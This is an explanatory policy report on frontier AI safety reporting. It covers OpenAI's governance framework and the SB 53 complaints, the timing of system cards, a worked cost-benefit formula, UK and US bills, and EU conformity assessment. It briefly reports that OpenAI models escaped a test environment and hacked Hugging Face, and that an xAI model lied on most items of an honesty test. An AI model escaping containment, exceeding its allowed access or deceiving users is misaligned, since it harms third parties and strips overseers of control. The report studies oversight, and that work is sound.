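OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and kept the Preparedness Framework in use alongside it. The new document covers four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It describes capability tiers 1 to 3 for every category except harmful manipulation.

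In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since violated SB 53 at least three times. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the releases were the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had not assigned any of them a tier in any of the four categories, and their system cards had no sections for those categories.

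OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, while the newer document describes how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and published the results, including Astra's "critical" rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

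The governance framework commits OpenAI to less than the accusation suggests. In it, OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for each model. It describes its approach to harmful manipulation and most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Harmful manipulation is also not among the catastrophic risks listed in SB 53, so the missing tier for it is the weakest part of the complaint.

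The card doesn't give a cyber tier, but this may be largely a difference in labels. Tier 3 describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and OpenAI describes Astra's critical rating in similar terms. Readers can work out roughly where the model stands, but the company should state the tier.

Loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain. OpenAI writes in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for Astra, SB 53 requires a summary of that assessment in the public report, whether or not the summary uses the word "tier". If OpenAI did not assess it, the company appears to have departed from its framework. OpenAI could answer that tests reported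 under other headings, such as tests of whether a model deceives its users, also assess loss of control. A court would then have to decide how closely a summary must follow the framework's categories.

The omission is also awkward because it came soon after OpenAI disclosed, in July, that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. Readers of the Astra card had more reason to want a clear assessment of loss of control than of any other risk.

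Neither complaint was about lateness. A system card can appear on launch day, run to hundreds of pages and still omit an assessment that the company committed to making. Omissions are harder to check than publication dates because someone has to compare the card with the framework line by line, as the Midas Project did. Even then, an outsider cannot tell whether the company skipped an assessment or only left it out of the card.

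### What the attorney general has done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since been investigating OpenAI, mainly over the July incident, in which the escaped models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Bonta announced the formal investigation in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, two weeks after the Midas Project's second complaint became public. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law.

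Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. That accusation is the closest to the Midas Project's complaints, but the department presents the suit as a response to the cybersecurity incidents rather than to gaps in system cards.

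State officials concluded that the hack did not trigger SB 53, Mission Local reported. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

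## Late reports in practice, and the argument over timing

In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, critics complained that people were already using new models for which developers had published no safety report. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that law in 2026, but in that case the company had published its safety reports by launch day.

| Release | Available from | Safety report | Gap |
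|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | No report |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade (Google) | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026, as the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 days |

These four releases became known because something was missing, so they can't show how often developers are late.

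### The 2025 cases

Deep Research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web at length and writes up its findings. OpenAI published its system card more than three weeks after the launch. Google took about as long with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that a Google spokesperson described a model card as "forthcoming" on 2 April, and that Google had still not published one by 9 April. The spokesperson also said that Google had tested the model before release. If so, Google finished its assessment on time and only the publication was late, but customers had to rely on the company's statement.

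At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading developers publicly promised to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety tests, limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote, none of these promises has a deadline, so a company could publish a report three weeks after a release and argue that it had kept its promise.

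Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to keep even these basic commitments were "clearly" releasing models too quickly. Late publication alone doesn't show that, but Google did not answer when the reporters asked whether it had given the model to British or American government evaluators. A "yes" could have helped support its account.

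Both delays were close to the maximum the EU code now allows for a full model report. For Deep Research, the 15-business-day limit would have fallen on 21 February 2025, four days before OpenAI published the card. But the code would also have required an interim report to the AI Office, and in early 2025 no regulator had a right to one.

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and never published a system card for it. The omission was probably consistent with the White House promise, which covered only models beyond the state of the art. It also meant that OpenAI decided for itself which of its models needed a report. The computing thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 leave developers less discretion, although usually only the developer knows how much computation it used.

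### Deep Think and the wrong model's card

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models reason for longer before answering. On 12 February 2026, Google gave subscribers to its top plan an upgraded version. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but it published none with the upgrade.

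Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher concludes that the upgraded Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all along. The new card supports this conclusion because it includes tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode.

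While the first explanation still stood, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown defended Google, arguing that anyone willing to spend enough on computation could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. He concluded that developers should test each model at a high level of spending when they first release it. On that view, a mode that only adds computation needs no new report. The argument is sound for such a mode, but it does not cover a change of model.

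The tests revealed no new danger. According to the card, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached several of Google's early-warning thresholds, but Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the same ones. For seven days, though, a careful outsider would have been reading the evaluation of a different model. California's SB 53 had taken effect six weeks before the release, so it required a report on 12 February if Deep Think ran on a new or substantially modified frontier model.

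### Has practice improved?

Developers have probably become more punctual in publishing reports. OpenAI had reports ready on launch day for both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, as California now requires. Among late reports, the delay fell from about three weeks in 2025 to one week in 2026, but that comparison covers only three releases, too few to establish a trend. A proper count would have to cover every release by every large developer and apply a rule for deciding which upgrades needed a report, which was the point at issue in the Deep Think dispute.

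The closest thing to a systematic figure covers safety frameworks rather than safety reports. The International AI Safety Report 2026, cited by Gallagher, found that 12 companies had published or updated a framework in 2025, but that outside assessments of whether companies followed them were still limited. Some of these frameworks were also late. xAI published a draft made up mostly of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline.

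### Arguments for reporting before release

A developer can act on an objection more easily before launch. Suppose an outside biologist reads a safety report and notices that the testers never gave the model the laboratory software its customers will use. Before launch, the developer can repeat the test and lose only a few days. After launch, other companies have built products on the model, and withdrawing it would hurt them too.

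But objections from people who cannot force a developer to act may change little, whether they come before or after launch. Critics of GPT-5.3-Codex had OpenAI's report on launch day and immediately complained that safeguards were missing, but OpenAI kept selling the model. Developers can also repair a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did when it changed one of Fable 5's filters within two days of launch. These points are a good answer where reports to the general public are concerned, but a weaker one for reports to a regulator that can order changes, because after launch the regulator cannot refuse a model without taking it away from its users.

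The case for early reports is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. A report that arrives two weeks later can warn people about a danger but can't remove it. Some people would therefore apply a strict rule only to open-weight models. Their point about recalls seems right, but hosted models can also do permanent harm. If someone uses one to steal medical records or to get past an obstacle in building a biological weapon, closing the account the same afternoon doesn't undo the harm.

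A national deadline also has limited reach. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, and British companies can download those models whether or not anyone in Britain has seen a safety report.

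The remaining argument is that, without an outside reader, the company that profits from a launch also judges whether the launch is safe. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework. That framework required the company to slow down if a model passed certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026.

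xAI provides a plainer example. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a model which acts independently, as coding models often do, gives more reason to worry about dishonesty. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns on these issues, but the threshold and the score are easy to compare.

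Developers would still write the reports under an earlier deadline. The pressure on them could even get worse, because if a report can delay a launch, everyone who wants the launch will want the report to be short and favourable. Gallagher's remedy is to have someone other than the developers set the standards, as an independent board does for company accounts in the United States. Still, a report filed before launch records what the company believed before it knew how the model would turn out. If an incident follows, investigators can compare what happened with that record, and the company can't change its reasoning to fit.

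### Arguments for allowing later reports

The main drawback of waiting is that people go without the model. This matters most in computer security, where models such as Astra and Mythos 5 can find unknown flaws in software before criminals do. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces a parliamentary exchange in which the British prime minister said that the country's cyber agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

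A delay need not do that much harm, however. The developer has to test the model before launch anyway, and staff can write most of the report during testing. Defenders can also get the model early, as they did with Mythos 5, and a regulator could read the report during such a preview. As the Commons committee points out, finding a flaw protects a service only if someone can identify the affected systems and deploy a fix, so an extra fortnight of discovery may bring less than a fortnight of added security. A public launch also gives attackers the same tool, unless the filters stop them.

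Developers also say that rushing a report makes it worse. There is some evidence for this from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both had to correct their launch-day cards for Fable 5 and Astra. The errors look minor, but a regulator who read the cards in the first week would have had the wrong information.

The developer chooses the launch date, which weakens this argument. A company that needs two more weeks to finish its report can launch two weeks later. It will be reluctant to wait if its rivals don't have to, which is a reason to apply the same deadline to all of them. Extra time also doesn't guarantee a fuller report. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card came a week after the Deep Think upgrade and gave only brief summaries of Google's tests for severe risks. The EU's combination of an interim report at launch and a full one later is a reasonable compromise.

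Real use also exposes problems that tests miss, as it did with Claude Code. Millions of users will try things that a few hundred testers never thought of. A report written after a month of use would have better evidence of how well filters work and what people ask for.

That would be a poor reason to skip the first report, though, because a month of complaints is much more informative if a regulator can compare them with what the developer predicted. The argument supports two reports, one before launch and another once there is some experience to describe. It also supports releasing a model to a few users first, which provides some of the same evidence while exposing fewer people. For the rarest and most serious harms, evidence from experience would come only after the harm had happened.

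The fourth argument is that regulators may be unable to read the reports in time. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small, and making developers wait for a review that never happens would delay them for no benefit. More money would help, as would outside evaluators who read reports on the regulator's behalf. An unread report also has some value, because an official who learns of an incident can open it that day instead of having to request it. Still, this is the hardest of the four arguments to dismiss. It does not change when developers should file, since filing is a small burden, but it is a strong reason not to make them wait for an answer.

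### When waiting pays: an example with invented numbers

The disagreement is partly about quantities. Suppose that a regulator could hold back a model while it reviews the safety report. Holding it back pays, on average, when

q · s · (h · D + I) > B · T

On the left is the harm that the review can be expected to prevent:

- q is the chance that the model has a serious flaw
- s is the chance that the review catches the flaw, if there is one
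- h is the harm that the flaw does each day while people use the model
- D is the number of days before someone would otherwise find and fix it
- I is any irreversible harm, which remains after the fix

The right side is the benefit lost by waiting, where B is the model's daily benefit and T is the number of days the review delays the launch. Customers can keep using the previous model during the review, so B should include only what the new model adds.

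In a hypothetical example, a new model has a 2% chance of a serious flaw, and a review catches half of such flaws. An undetected flaw causes €5 million of harm a day for 30 days. The model brings €0.2 million of benefit a day, and the review takes 15 days.

| | No irreversible harm | €1 billion of irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the review catches a flaw (q · s) | 1% | 1% |
| Harm if the flaw reaches users (h · D + I) | €150 million | €1,150 million |
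| Expected harm prevented | €1.5 million | €11.5 million |
| Cost of waiting (B · T) | €3 million | €3 million |
| Does waiting pay? | No | Yes |

With no irreversible harm, waiting for a 15-day review costs twice as much as it saves. Even a review that caught every flaw would only break even. The regulator would do better to shorten the review, since waiting saves more than it costs if the review takes less than seven and a half days. A 15-day review breaks even at €150 million of irreversible harm. With €1 billion at stake, the review could take up to 57 days and still be worthwhile.

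The result also depends on the regulator's staff. If they are so busy that they catch one flaw in ten instead of one in two, the expected harm prevented falls to €2.3 million even in the €1 billion case, which is less than the delay costs. The review has to catch at least 13% of serious flaws to justify the delay. A legislature that lets an authority hold back models without giving it the staff to examine them could therefore make matters worse.

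If the developer receives the whole benefit of an early launch but would bear only a tenth of the harm, its expected saving from waiting is €1.15 million, well under the €3 million cost. It would launch at once, although society as a whole would be better off if it waited. Letting companies judge themselves is therefore a concern even when they are honest. Making developers liable for more of the harm would bring their interests closer to society's.

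Publishing the report on launch day, with no waiting period, removes the cost of delay. Outside readers cannot catch a flaw before launch, but they may find it sooner afterwards. If they catch half of serious flaws, and do so after 10 days rather than 30, they prevent an expected €1 million of harm. In the case with no irreversible harm, this is better than holding the model back. In the case with irreversible harm, it may not reduce the €1 billion at all, because the damage could be complete before anyone has finished reading the report.

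Different numbers can easily give the opposite answers. At €1 million of benefit a day, waiting 15 days would cost €15 million and would not be worthwhile even with €1 billion at stake. Nobody knows q for a frontier model, and the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened is especially hard to estimate. The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which a review holds up a safe model for months, and rivals that might release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. It treats a 1% chance of losing €1.15 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of €11.5 million. Many people would pay more than €11.5 million to avoid that risk, which favours waiting.

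### The British proposal

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models before release when developers agree, but it is not a regulator. In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. One question in its published invitation, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), was whether the law should require safety testing before release or let companies decide which of their models needed it.

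The committee published its report on 18 November and listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. One is the lack of evidence before release that a model is safe. Several others would affect how useful such evidence would be. The government has no statutory right of access to models, nobody independently verifies developers' claims, and no authority can restrict or halt a deployment. The committee lists irreversible release as a separate gap, which fits the calculation above. It also notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the institute's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

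The prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded in part on 30 November. He told MPs that four principles should guide AI policy: human control, transparency, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Transparency would mean that developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly. Independent verification would mean that independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, check whether developers are managing risks effectively. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles but pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

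As Burnham described them, the principles do not include a deadline for safety reports or a power to stop a release. He presented them as the start of an international conversation, to continue during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A committee's recommendations do not bind the government, but by convention it replies within two months, so a formal answer is due around 18 January 2027.

### The Senate draft

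US Senate negotiators have discussed going further than disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

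The proposed power to block a launch would work only if the government had evidence in time to use it, and the negotiators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. The draft would also override state AI laws. If it replaced SB 53 without setting its own reporting deadline, the public could lose the launch-day report.

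Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said in September that he might hold another. The Senate negotiators had published no text by 14 September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) named three serious frontier AI bills on 4 December, and the negotiators' draft was not one of them.

### From the House draft to three rival bills

On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released an initial House proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes twice-yearly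 audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

Audits on a fixed calendar don't solve the timing problem very well. An auditor who visited OpenAI in January and July 2026 would have finished before the company released Astra in September, and would have returned four months after the release. The auditor could still check whether the company follows its own procedures, which no outsider can learn from a system card. But the audit would have to be tied to releases for its findings to affect a launch.

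The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that this would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Trahan's office replied that transparency and auditing standards belonged at the federal level and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

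On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from the larger draft. It went to two House committees. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, independent audits and incident reporting among the bill's requirements, which increase with the size of the developer. The very largest developers would have to hire private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department, called independent verification organisations, to assess how they manage risk on an ongoing basis (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark had earlier proposed a similar system, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop the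 methods of checking.

OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and there were also two stronger proposals. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws, so California's launch-day deadline would still apply.

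| Proposal | Who examines the model or developer | What must happen before release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards to meet | Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve the model | New bill, without Republican support |
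| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The model must pass tests against government standards, before internal use as well | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The MONITOR Act would move furthest from disclosure towards approval, because developers would need permission for each release. Whether this was worth the delay would depend on how long the regulator took (T in the example) and how much its evaluators could find (s). The SAFE AI Act might do better on both, since evaluators working inside a company could examine a model during development instead of waiting for a report. It would need enough skilled evaluators, and they would have to remain independent of colleagues they saw every day. The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would bring companies'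 incentives closer to the public interest.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The White House's SI Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, but this deadline does not require them to complete an audit before any particular release. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

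## How pre-market conformity assessment works, and how model reports differ

Under the proposed MONITOR Act, a US regulator would have to approve each frontier model before its release. European product law also requires checks before sale, but for many products the maker does the checking alone, and no official sees the product before it is sold.

### A toy train

Suppose a company wants to sell a wooden train for two-year-olds in the EU. Toy law sets essential requirements, which specify the result and let the maker choose the method. For example, small parts must not create a risk of choking. That requirement is too general to test directly, so European standards bodies write harmonised standards that turn such requirements into measurements. Under the toy standard EN 71-1, a tester drops the train and pulls and twists its wheels with a set force. The train fails if any piece that comes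 off fits entirely inside a small metal cylinder that represents a young child's throat.

The company doesn't have to use the standard, but doing so gives it a legal advantage. Under Article 15 of the EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, reproduced in Eduverse's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport*, authorities must presume that a toy that conforms to a published standard meets the essential requirements covered by that standard. An official who thought the train dangerous would have to overcome that presumption.

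Next the company compiles a technical file with the design, the risk analysis and the test results. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking sole responsibility for the toy's compliance, and puts the letters CE on the train or its packaging. According to the European Commission's *Manufacturers*, the company may sell the train only after it has done all this.

CE Check's *Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* describes two routes, only one of which requires an outside check. If the company has applied harmonised standards that cover every essential requirement, it can assess the train itself, as the makers of most toys do. If it has not, or if no suitable standards exist, it must send the design to a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU country for this work. The notified body examines a specimen and issues a certificate, and the company must then ensure that every train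 it produces matches the specimen. The new regulation applies from August 2030, but the 2009 directive that governs toys until then has the same two routes.

The European Union's *CE marking* explains that no central EU body grants permission to use the CE mark. When a notified body has taken part, its four-digit number must appear beside the letters, so a buyer can tell from the box whether one was involved or the maker alone declared that the product complies.

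The company must keep the technical file for at least ten years and give it to a national authority on request. Authorities can also check toys already in shops. The conformity mark refers only to a toy's compliance when the company placed it on the market.

These later checks are patchy. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports on a coordinated check of nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products. More than four in ten lacked key details, which can include the name of a responsible person in the EU. The authorities examined only the listings, so the figure doesn't show how many products were dangerous. Still, an authority will struggle to pursue a seller it cannot identify. The Commission's 2026 work programme announced reviews of the laws on standards, CE marking and market surveillance, which the European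 Parliamentary Research Service (2026) groups as the "European product act".

### The same procedure for high-risk AI

The AI Act extends this procedure to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, but not to general-purpose models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when one company builds an AI agent on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The model falls under the rules that lead to a model report, and the agent needs a conformity assessment if its use is high-risk.

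A system can be high-risk because of its use or the product that contains it. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires outside assessment. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed this category. An AI feature that only adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

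Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems: remote identification, categorisation by biometric data, emotion recognition | The maker if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
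| AI in toys, lifts, medical devices and other Annex I products | Whoever the product's own law requires, with the AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery was in the last group until the 2026 amendments moved it out. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028.

The first route, internal control, covers some decisions that greatly affect people, such as hiring. Suppose a company, Cedar, sells software that ranks job applicants, built on the model that Birch releases in March 2027. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a system of this kind. The software extracts information from CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and draws up a shortlist for a human recruiter.

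Articles 9 to 15 of the Act would require Cedar to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, and document the design. The system must keep logs, come with clear information for employers, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure. Cedar checks its own documentation and quality management system against these requirements. It then signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. Employers can start using the software without approval from any authority or notified body.

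Cedar may find it hard to complete this assessment properly because Birch has some of the evidence. Cedar might need to know, for example, what data Birch used in training or how Birch tested the model for bias. Punzi and colleagues warn that such gaps can prevent the maker of a high-risk system from showing that it complies, and can leave the employer unable to oversee the system. Birch's model report would help little, since it goes to the AI Office and focuses on catastrophes. Under the amended Act, Cedar and Birch must agree in writing on what information and technical access Birch will provide, and authorities can fine companies that fail to do so.

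When a biometric system goes through outside assessment, a notified body examines the maker's quality management system and technical documentation. It can see the training and test data, demand further tests or run its own. If no other means can settle whether the system complies, it can also get access to the trained model. The maker cannot sell the system without the notified body's certificate. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. This is a rare case in which a public authority decides before sale whether a system complies.

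The amendments also made the AI Office responsible for outside assessments of certain systems whose makers developed the underlying model. If Birch launched an emotion-recognition system in 2028 and had no harmonised standards to apply, the AI Office would have to ensure that a notified body assessed the system before sale. Birch would pay the notified body directly. But for the model that powers the system, the Office would only receive a report, possibly three weeks after release.

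### Late standards and later dates

Much of this depends on standards that were still unfinished when the rules were due to start. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues counted seven main drafts. The one on quality management had been through public consultation, while the other six, on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and bias, were still working drafts. The standards bodies had adopted a faster procedure and aimed to finish by the end of the year.

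Without standards, more makers need a notified body. A biometrics company cannot choose to assess itself. A toy maker with a high-risk AI component cannot either, because the rewritten Article 43 allows self-assessment only if the maker has applied standards, or the Commission's substitute, that cover the AI requirements as well as the toy. Cedar could still assess itself, but it would get no presumption of conformity and would have to decide alone what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

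Notified bodies also need time to prepare. Those that already assess products such as medical devices may assess AI in these products if they meet certain conditions. However, they must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendments, by late January 2028. They must specify in the application which kinds of AI they can assess. One of the new categories covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models.

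The shortage of standards was the main reason for the new timetable. The original date was 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in products. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), Parliament voted for the delay by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original Annex III date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). As a result, in December 2026 the Commission can already enforce the duties on frontier models, but recruitment software does not yet need a conformity assessment under the AI Act.

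Systems that reach the market before the new dates are also exempt from assessment until their design changes significantly. If Cedar sells a single copy on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other employers without an assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. Cedar therefore has a reason to launch early and then to avoid improvements large enough to end the exemption.

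### Comparing the two procedures

The last column below describes a frontier model whose developer has signed the EU code.

| | Toy | High-risk AI system | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | One design, for children of a given age | One system, for a stated purpose | A model and its versions, for almost any purpose |
| Standard applied | Legal requirements, with published tests and limits | Legal requirements, with standards still in preparation | General legal duties, the code and the developer's own framework |
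| Who judges | The maker, or a notified body where standards do not cover everything | The maker for most listed uses; a notified body for some biometric systems and products | The developer |
| When | Before sale | Before sale | Risk assessment before release; full report up to 15 business days after |
| What blocks the sale | A failed assessment or a missing certificate | A failed assessment or a missing certificate | The developer's own finding that a risk is unacceptable |
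| What the public sees | The CE mark; under the new regulation, a digital product passport | The CE mark and, for most Annex III uses, a database entry | A summary where the code requires one, and usually a system card |

In all three cases, authorities can investigate after the sale and order a product off the market.

On timing, the model report compares better with pre-market assessment than the term "pre-market" might suggest. Birch and the toy company must both assess their own products before selling them. The toy company sends its file to an authority only if asked, whereas the AI Office receives a report on every model the code covers, within weeks at most.

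The code is more lenient than product law about unfinished paperwork. A toy company that completed a train's technical file three weeks after the first sale would break the law, even if the train was safe. Product law also provides for a third party when the maker's own judgement isn't enough. Signatories of the code often have to bring in independent evaluators, but there is no certificate for those evaluators to withhold if they find problems.

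### No agreed pass mark

Self-assessment works fairly well for toys because the company doesn't write the test. The cylinder is the same size for every toy maker in Europe. If an authority suspects a false declaration, it can buy the train in a shop and repeat the test in an afternoon.

A frontier developer chooses many of its own tests and decides what result would be unacceptable. Suppose Birch's model helps novices complete 30% of the steps in a laboratory task related to biological weapons, compared with 20% for novices who have only a search engine. No law or standard establishes whether a gain of ten percentage points is too much. Birch could reasonably launch with extra filters while a competitor with the same score withheld its model. An authority that reproduced the results would still have to argue about how to interpret them.

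A toy maker can't exempt its toy trains from the choking test, but an AI company that writes its own limits can decide when they apply. xAI, for example, exempted a coding model from its honesty threshold.

The code of practice only partly fills this gap, since it leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer. The recitals to the 2026 amendments state that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. A company that follows the code therefore has less protection than a toy maker that follows EN 71-1. This disadvantages developers, but it's sensible while the science is so unsettled, since the Commission would otherwise have to presume that a model was safe because it had passed an outdated test.

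Agreed limits for models may come eventually, at least for narrower questions such as how well a company protects its weights from theft. The pace of model development is a serious obstacle. The standards for high-risk AI were still unfinished when the rules were due to apply, and Anthropic published system cards for two successive versions of Fable during 2026. By the time a committee agreed on a test for one generation of models, developers might have replaced those models with ones that scored close to 100% on it.

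High-risk AI will not have a pass mark like the toy maker's cylinder either. The Act does not specify how accurate recruitment software must be, and most of the draft standards, judging by their subjects, concern how a company manages its work. A conformity assessment of Cedar's software will therefore probably examine whether Cedar followed a careful procedure and met targets it had largely set itself. In that respect, the assessment will be more like a model report than a toy test.

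### No single purpose

Conformity assessment also depends on knowing what a product is for. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes the assessment as fixing a baseline of the system's intended purpose and the conditions under which it works properly. Everyone can then compare the system's later behaviour with it. One of Ferrario's examples is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. Its maker can test it on past cases from similar hospitals and count the mistakes.

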